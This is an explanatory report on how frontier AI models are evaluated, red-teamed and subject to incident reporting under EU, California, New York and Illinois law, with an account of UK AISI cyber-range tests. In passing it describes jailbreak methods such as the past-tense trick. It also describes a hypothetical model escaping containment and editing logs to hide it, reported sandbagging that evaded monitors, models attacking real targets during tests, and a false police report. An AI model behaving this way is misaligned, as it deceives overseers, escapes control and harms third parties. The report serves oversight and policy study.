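# Model evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reporting as sources of knowledge about frontier AI risks

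## Why governments need evidence about frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions and work through tasks on a computer. Only a few companies train such models. They are usually called developers, though the EU's AI Act calls them providers. Laws mostly identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's Act requires developers to test the most powerful models, including by deliberately attacking them, and to report serious incidents. California and the US states that have followed it leave the choice of tests largely to the developer, but require it to disclose how it manages the risks and to report what goes wrong. Lawmakers imposed these duties largely because they do not know what the models can do, and the developers do not fully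 know either.

### What developers cannot foresee

No engineer decides what a language model will do, as one would when writing an ordinary program. The developer sets up a neural network, which contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and runs a procedure that gradually adjusts them until the network gets better at something measurable, such as predicting the next word of a text. Any skill at chemistry or at breaking into computers is a by-product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, that the training goal captures only part of what the developer wants.

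Developers can forecast training loss, a measure of the network's prediction errors, quite well, because it falls smoothly as models grow. Particular skills are harder to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites work by Owen on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, in which computation predicted the overall score but not the score on any individual task. This makes such forecasts less useful to a government that worries about one task in particular.

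Researchers disagree about whether models gain skills suddenly. Some apparent jumps come from how tests are scored, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can show a sudden jump where one that gives partial credit would show gradual improvement. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody has conclusively verified the assumptions behind claims of "emergent" capabilities. Those assumptions are that the skill is new and general, that simpler models lack it, and that the model has not just memorised the answers.

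By contrast, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. Performance improved steadily with model size for some seeds but jumped suddenly for others. At certain sizes, the models split into those that could do the task and those that couldn't, and this split remained under a finer measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar jumps during training, with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. The jumps happened when a model learned which parts of its input mattered for the task.

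The largest of those five models had 410 million parameters, and frontier models have billions or trillions, so it is a guess that the finding applies to them. If it does, a developer that trains one frontier model sees only one of the outcomes that chance could have produced, and it cannot use small trial models to predict which one. The sceptics' point is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a skill that grew smoothly on a measure nobody was tracking still comes as a surprise.

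A model's capabilities can still change after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains come increasingly from further training on specific tasks and from letting a model do more computation before it answers. Developers cannot determine what a finished model can do by inspecting its internals, because methods for tracing how an input leads to an output remain unreliable, so the remaining option is to test it.

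### What governments are not told

Developers keep most of what they learn about their models to themselves. Outsiders often do not see the training data, the safety problems found during development or the results of internal tests. Some of this secrecy is for legitimate reasons, such as security and protecting trade secrets. But outsiders cannot repeat the work to learn the same things, since training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The models on sale are also not always the ones that matter. Bengio and colleagues say that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they offer to the public.

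In-house use also creates a circular problem for regulators, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Whether a law covers a developer depends on facts such as how much computation it used, what its models can do and how it uses them. The regulator needs those facts to establish that the law applies, but has no power to demand them until it has done so. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model that officials never knew existed.

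Regulators in some other industries have more access to new technology. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point to aviation regulators, who may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators, who have privileged access to new products. As an example of what happens without such access, they note that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications.

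Governments use training computation as a proxy for danger because they lack a better measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that regulating by capability would be more direct, but capabilities often become known only after training or even after release. The proxy is also becoming less reliable, because a model can become more capable by doing more computation while answering, which doesn't change the amount used in training.

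### Three tools and one invented model

Evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reporting are used to answer different questions, as the example of an invented model, Heron, illustrates. Late in training, Heron's developer notices that the model repairs faulty code unusually well, and suspects that its skill at finding flaws could also help it break into systems.

A model evaluation is a planned test, under recorded conditions, of what a model can do or tends to do. To test what a hypothetical model called Heron can do, the developer puts it in a sealed network with fifty programs, each containing a flaw that cannot have been in Heron's training data. The developer gives Heron tools and time, then counts the break-ins, say 31. A second evaluation tests what Heron tends to do. Testers give it a routine maintenance job, leave an administrator's password in a nearby file without mentioning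 it, and watch whether Heron uses it.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a model or its protections fail. Heron's developer has trained it to refuse requests for attacks, so the testers try to get around the refusals. They split an attack into innocent-looking pieces, or ask in a language that was rare in the training data. They might also phrase the request in the past tense, which Bengio and colleagues report has worked on real models. One success proves that the protections have a hole, but a week of failures doesn't prove that they have none, because red teams miss things, especially when they have little access or time.

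Incident reporting is the recording and sharing of cases in which a system has failed or been misused in a potentially harmful way. For example, six months after Heron's release, a hospital might find that an intruder used it to get into patient records, and the developer would file a report. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers also report near misses, in which the harm did not materialise, such as when Heron tries to reach a computer outside its sealed network and a firewall stops it. A report can establish that a problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how many similar cases went unnoticed.

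Model evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reporting cannot substitute for one another. Suppose that Heron breaks into 31 programs in an evaluation, resists the red team and has no reported incidents after a year. These results would fit a model with a dangerous capability and effective safeguards, but they would also fit a model that people are misusing without being detected.

### From a test result to a risk

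Capability, propensity, safeguard, hazard and risk mean different things, but a press release can use them interchangeably. Heron's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well, gives it the right tools and gets it to try. Its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted in a given setting. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as refusal training, an output filter or a limit on who gets access. A hazard, in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An intruder with access to Heron is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely a successful attack is and how badly it would harm the hospital.

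So a score is a long way from a risk. There are five steps, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. Result. Heron broke into 31 of 50 programs. The evidence is the record of the test: the conditions, the number of attempts, and a check that the scoring counted real break-ins.
2. Capability. The score reflects what Heron can do. It may be too high, if Heron found a shortcut or had seen the answers, or too low, if the testers gave it poor tools or it performed below its ability. Fresh tasks help with the first problem and a harder effort to draw out its best performance helps with the second.
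3. Access. Someone who would misuse the capability can get at it. This depends on the terms of release, on whether the safeguards hold and on how well the developer guards the parameters against theft. Adversarial testing belongs mainly here.
4. Use. People with bad intentions would choose Heron and would do better with it than with the tools they already have. Only experiments with people, or observation of actual attackers, can show this.
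5. Harm. The attacks work on real targets, with defenders who notice and software that gets repaired, and the damage is serious. Laboratory tests say little about this. Incident reports say more, though late.

An accident involves no malicious user, so the middle of the chain changes. Access becomes the permissions an operator gives Heron, and Heron's propensity replaces the user's intention.

The uncertainties in the four links between these steps multiply. If the high estimate of each link's probability is three times the low one, which would be a narrow range for this field, the high estimate for the whole chain is 81 times the low one. This range doesn't include any estimate of how bad the harm would be.

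Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Benchmarks (standard tests) did not reveal the problem, because the adjusted models scored close to the more reliable originals. Bengio and colleagues call this failure of tests to predict real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap needs to be closed promptly. Until it is, *The Closing Window* observes, it is hard to translate a benchmark result into a level of risk, and even harder to set a red line.

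### The evidence dilemma

All this evidence takes time to gather, while the best models improve from month to month. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an evidence dilemma. A government that responds too early risks entrenching policies that do not work, but one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. A government that waits for proof also faces a further delay, because a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

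Some legislators have tried to partly solve this problem by requiring developers to produce the missing evidence. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, follows the "trust but verify" principle of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described it as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", and New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks. Such laws reduce the risk of locking in the wrong rules, but they do less to reduce the public's exposure to harm, since the models stay in use while the reports come in.

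In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in early 2025, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue for taking this approach without further delay. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, including the California governor's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. They worry that demands for evidence before action can serve to delay it. They recall how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries kept asking for more research, and quote S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also argue that the existing evidence tends to understate risk, because companies disclose selectively, subtle harms are harder to measure, and a disaster without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had launched successfully nine times before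 the flight that destroyed it.

The tobacco comparison shows that an industry has a motive to stall, but not that the feared harms of AI are real. The paper's better argument does not depend on proving those harms. Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists fifteen process measures, including registration of models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports.

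Documentation needs to be compulsory because even careful companies have a legal reason to avoid writing down dangers. Casper and colleagues cite standard legal advice that warns firms against putting hazards in writing, where an opposing lawyer may find them, and argue that companies will tend to keep thin records unless they have a duty to document. They answer the complaint that paperwork is a burden by saying that the large developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Some fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, and they reply that this would mean the information had persuaded people, which is the point of evidence-based policy. The second reply is stronger. The claim that the costs are slight is easy to accept for registering a model but harder to accept for an independent assessment, for which the paper gives no figures.

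The two camps agree on more than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and sixteen others wrote the academic article that Casper and colleagues criticise most, but they wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. They also called for a registry, evaluations, red-teaming and incident reporting, though they did not say what part regulators should play in them. The camps still disagree, mostly about whether these measures should be compulsory, but also about who would read the results. Kolt and colleagues want the agency that receives the information to be able to keep secrets, understand what it gets, act on it and stay independent, and they admit that governments have yet to build up that combination.

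In February 2025 Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against their fifteen measures. The European Union had nine fully in place. The United States had one, a national AI institute, and the paper warned that it might soon close.

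## What the laws require developers to test and report

When Casper and colleagues made their count in February 2025, no US state had a law on frontier models, and the EU's duties for such models did not take effect until that August. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and the main duties of Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028. Of these laws, only the EU's directly requires developers to test their models.

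### The four duties in Article 55

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models by the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, used to train them. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers of models above 10^23 operations have transparency and copyright duties. Above 10^25, the EU treats a model as posing "systemic risk", which broadly means that its effects could spread across the EU's market or society, and its developer must also comply with Article 55. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already above this threshold when CSET wrote in July 2025, so Article 55 covers models well behind today's frontier.

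Under Article 55(1)(a), the developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also carry out and document adversarial testing, so a written testing policy alone is not enough. The Act does not specify which tests to run or what result counts as a pass.

Article 55(1)(b) requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model. The developer of the invented model Heron would count the 31 break-ins under its evaluation duty and examine the later steps of access, use and harm under its assessment duty.

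Article 55(1)(c) requires the developer to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them, along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and sometimes to national authorities. The article requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguished this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission has also published a template for reporting incidents with models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

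Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement produces little evidence about the model, but it helps keep the other evidence relevant, since someone who steals the parameters can remove the safeguards that the developer tested.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed rules for high-risk systems but did not delay Article 55, which already applied. A developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

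### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

CSET describes the Act as "relatively vague" about how developers should carry out these duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into a procedure.

The Code is voluntary. Developers must comply with the Act, but they may show that they do so in some other way. According to CSET, signing appeals to developers because regulators will treat adherence to the Code as showing compliance, which reduces paperwork and legal doubt. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support, while Meta had said it would not sign.

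The procedure applies whenever a developer faces a major decision about deployment, such as a release or a significant update. It must always examine four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

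Next, the developer gathers evidence. It can use scientific literature, incident databases and interviews, but the Code also requires state-of-the-art evaluations of each risk. CSET gives benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than with the other resources they have. Samwald and colleagues also require proper elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it. Testers should put in as much effort as a realistic misuser could, and reduce the chance that a model hides its ability. Without this requirement, a developer could comply by running a weak test that finds nothing.

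The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and compares the estimate with limits it set in advance. If a risk is over the limit, the developer must reduce it and assess the model again before release. Heron's developer might have decided beforehand that a model able to break into more than 25 of the 50 programs needs extra safeguards. After seeing 31 break-ins, it can't raise the limit to 35. CSET considers this commitment critical because commercial pressure is strongest just before a release. But the developer still picks the limit, and if it had chosen 35 from the start, 31 break-ins wouldn't have required extra safeguards.

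Developers must put all of this in a model report, where they have to justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable. They must send the report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. CSET complains that developers need to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

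The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and they depend on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights protections

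The rules treat a power cut as more urgent than a death, probably because a disrupted grid or a compromised network can keep doing damage while the authorities wait to hear about it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the campaign group's assessment of AI companies, lists what developers must include in an incident report: the timeline, the harm, who was affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. After the first report, developers must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These commitments also require them to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report them.

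### What SB 53 requires

California's law bases its requirements on the developer's own plan. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

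A large developer must publish a safety framework (the statute calls it a "frontier AI framework") that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them, applying mitigations, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased parameters from theft, and managing the risks of using its own models internally.

The framework covers "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. The developer's model must foreseeably and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer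 or user. Information already publicly accessible in similar form doesn't count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price. The EU's specified risks of manipulation and cyber offence have no such casualty threshold.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The law does not specify which tests to run, how often to run them or how good they should be, so a developer's testing duties depend on what it committed to in its framework. If it committed to testing for hacking skill before every release, it is legally required to run that test, even if its rivals are not.

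When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include the report in the system card, a document companies already publish with new models. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Any developer may black out trade secrets or security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, give its reasons, and keep the original for five years.

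Some of the information never becomes public. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This gives the state at least a partial view of systems that companies use in-house but do not sell.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

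Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute covers four kinds of incident:

- Theft or tampering. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
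- Catastrophic harm. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control. A frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied all of Heron's parameters but had not yet hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require Heron's developer to report the theft. It also would not require a report of the intrusion into the hospital's patient records, in which a human attacker used Heron and nobody was injured. The developer might report the intrusion voluntarily, but under the EU Code it could well count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due in five days.

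SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. Under this definition, a theft of parameters counts if it leads to property damage or loss, even when nobody is hurt. The definition helps decide which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen what the company must report.

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only type of incident that can be reportable without causing harm. The law exempts deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so deception during other evaluations can still be reportable.

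Suppose testers tell Heron they are about to shut it down, leave it a way to disable its monitoring, and watch whether it lies about what it did. If Heron lies, the developer has nothing to report, because the testers designed the test to bring out deception. Suppose instead that during the fifty-program hacking test, Heron escapes its sealed network and edits the logs to hide the escape. The exemption does not apply, because the testers designed that test to measure hacking. The developer must report the episode if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If Heron had escaped without trying to hide it, the deception clause would not cover the escape.

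The exemption makes sense because without it, a developer that looked hard for deception would have to report each serious case it found, while a developer that never looked would report nothing. But many tests look for several kinds of bad behaviour at once, and the statute does not explain when such a test is "designed to elicit" deception. The clause also covers only deception against the developer, so a model that lies to a stranger on the internet seems to fall outside it. The statute sets no numerical threshold for "materially increased". The company that would have to file the report makes the first judgement on each of these questions.

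In an incident report, California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also file reports, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only those from developers.

Nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, reported that their contents would go to state legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

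Only large developers face civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a broader reporting duty. The version of the RAISE Act described in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* made an incident reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. Under that definition, the theft of Heron's parameters might have been reportable on the day the developer noticed it.

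An amendment later replaced that wording. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article and adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. It also based the heavier duties on revenue instead of computation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. Companies now have one definition to follow in both states, but New York's definition no longer covers most near misses.

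The amended Act is still stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to delay reporting by prolonging an investigation. The safety framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

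New York also requires every large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This helps the regulator find out which companies the law covers, but it relies on companies to come forward, and the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The office can make further rules, including ones that require developers to provide more information after an incident than the short initial report contains.

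Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law substantially modelled on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same definition of an incident, 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Illinois adds a yearly third-party audit and requires developers to publish their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format.

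Illinois requires large developers to have a safety framework from January 2028 and to hire an auditor from the same date, or 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The duty to report incidents has no starting date of its own, so it presumably applies from 1 January 2027, when the Act comes into force according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

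| Law | Who is covered | Testing required, or only its disclosure | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | What is published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the voluntary Code | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue | Testing, including adversarial testing | Serious incidents; under the Code, also a model report before release | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Code: summaries of framework and model report, under limited conditions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
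| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Disclosure, plus whatever testing the developer's framework promises | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | Framework and transparency reports; anonymised incident report to the legislature and governor from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
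| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour cases as in California | As in California, with the incident report from 2028; list of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
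| Illinois SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | As in California | As in California, plus an outside audit of compliance | As in New York | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general; 24-hour cases as in California | As in New York, with the incident report by 2029; redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### Required tests and promised tests

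The EU and state laws differ most clearly in how they treat a developer that would rather not test for a risk. Suppose Heron's developer never tests the model's hacking ability. In the EU, it has broken the law unless it can show that its other evaluations were enough to identify and mitigate the systemic risks. In California, it has broken the law if its framework commits it to such a test, but it may well have complied if the framework only describes a general process for "considering relevant capabilities".

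SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise little, because a specific commitment creates a liability that a vague one does not. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publicity may encourage stronger commitments, because competitors, journalists and customers can compare frameworks and see which developers have promised least, but it is unclear whether that pressure is strong enough. New York's requirement for detail should also discourage vague commitments.

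There is a reasonable case for California's choice. Specific tests written into law in 2025 might have remained there after they became outdated for newer models, whereas a framework can change every year. The EU handles the same problem by requiring the state of the art without defining it, which keeps the duty current but leaves developers and regulators to argue about what it means. Neither approach sets a maximum level of risk, so under both the Code and SB 53 the developer decides how much is acceptable.

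The public, including outside researchers, may learn more from California's law than from the Code, even though California's reporting duty is weaker. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office full model reports, but most of their content stays confidential. While California receives far less information, it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their results.

The two systems overlap for the largest companies. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions, given the cost. A company that evaluates a model for the EU can summarise the same evaluations in its Californian report. The gap between the systems matters more for a developer that stays out of the EU market. It also matters more for incidents, because one regulator doesn't automatically receive evidence gathered for another.

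### The federal position

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires frontier developers to test their models or report incidents. Two bills on the subject, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, have not become law.

California and New York can each designate federal reporting standards that are equivalent to their own or stricter, and a developer may then follow those standards instead. New York would still require a copy of each report. In Illinois, the federal standards would also have to include independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could also replace the state duties with weaker ones.

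The White House has tried to get reports without a statute. On 10 October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to notify federal authorities immediately when an AI agent gets out of control or face the consequences, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios and mentions no specific sanctions or way of monitoring compliance. The demand covers near misses that the state laws leave out, but it lacks the definition of an incident, the deadline in hours or days, and the stated penalty that make those laws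 enforceable.

A month later the task force took a very different approach from the October warning. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report relaying Bloomberg, describes a White House meeting at which officials urged government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months. An unnamed official said the existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing important information. The worry is plausible, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet. At the time of the meeting, a senior defence official was still working with the companies on protocols for reporting incidents.

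Six of the companies made commitments under the White House Accord, which they signed with President Trump in September. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to have its own team and an outside auditor overseeing model safety by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The Accord is not binding, so a company would not break the law by missing these deadlines.

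## What capability tests show

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws name particular tests, so evaluators have to choose a danger, design tasks that represent it and decide what the scores mean. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests many models before their release, has described one of its cyber evaluations in enough detail for readers to follow these choices.

### One evaluation from beginning to end

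AISI began with the threat of an attacker who has already got into a company's network and wants to take over the rest of it. Its older tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But these challenges did not represent the threat well, because each tests one skill on its own and a real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines.

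AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. Evaluators count the steps a model completes, so they can distinguish a model that fails near the end from one that fails at the start. The range is easier to attack than many real targets because it has no active defenders, it lacks common security tools, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

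To get the model's best performance, AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure how much work it has done.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

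Evaluators compare such scores with human performance to interpret them. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. Without those figures, a model's score of 55% in biology would look mediocre, even though it would be higher than the experts' score. Answering questions well does not show that a model can help someone in a laboratory. Testing that requires trials with human participants.

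The last step is to compare the result with a threshold, but AISI set none for this range. It concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, and that it was uncertain whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A developer also has to decide whether such a result calls for extra safeguards.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

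Each of the three complete attacks shows that Mythos Preview could take over that network under those conditions, provided that it did the work itself and did not exploit a flaw in the test. The seven failures are harder to interpret. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because it ran out of tokens, had poor tools, misunderstood the task or held back on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it.

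AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, shows that a failed test can be weak evidence of a model's limits. The range simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version may really have been unable to complete it, but the April result gave grounds for reassurance about the model for only about a month.

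In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the token limit alone can affect test results. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and also used data from two of AISI's cyber tests. On the five benchmarks, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. When a conversation grew too long for a model to handle, the software replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue.

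The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. One version of the experiment gave them feedback on whether each answer was right, and the other confirmed only that the software had saved it. Scores on several benchmarks, including the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, kept rising well beyond the usual token limit, while other benchmarks showed weaker gains. Newer models usually did better with large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore underestimate progress.

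The high scores in this experiment also require careful interpretation. Being told hundreds of times that an answer is wrong helps a great deal with an exam question, but a scientist working on an open problem gets nothing like that feedback. A hacker often does, because it is clear whether an attack has worked. The version with feedback is therefore fairly realistic for cyber tests, but for some of the others it provides more help than would be available in practice. However, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately applied the same simple methods to every benchmark, so an evaluator who tailored the tools to one task might get better results from the same model.

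Strong elicitation has also become dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the models used that access to act against real targets. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests and then tightened internet access. The change was necessary, but it can leave a model with fewer tools than a real attacker would have, which makes the model's failures even weaker evidence that it lacks a capability.

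### What ten attempts can show

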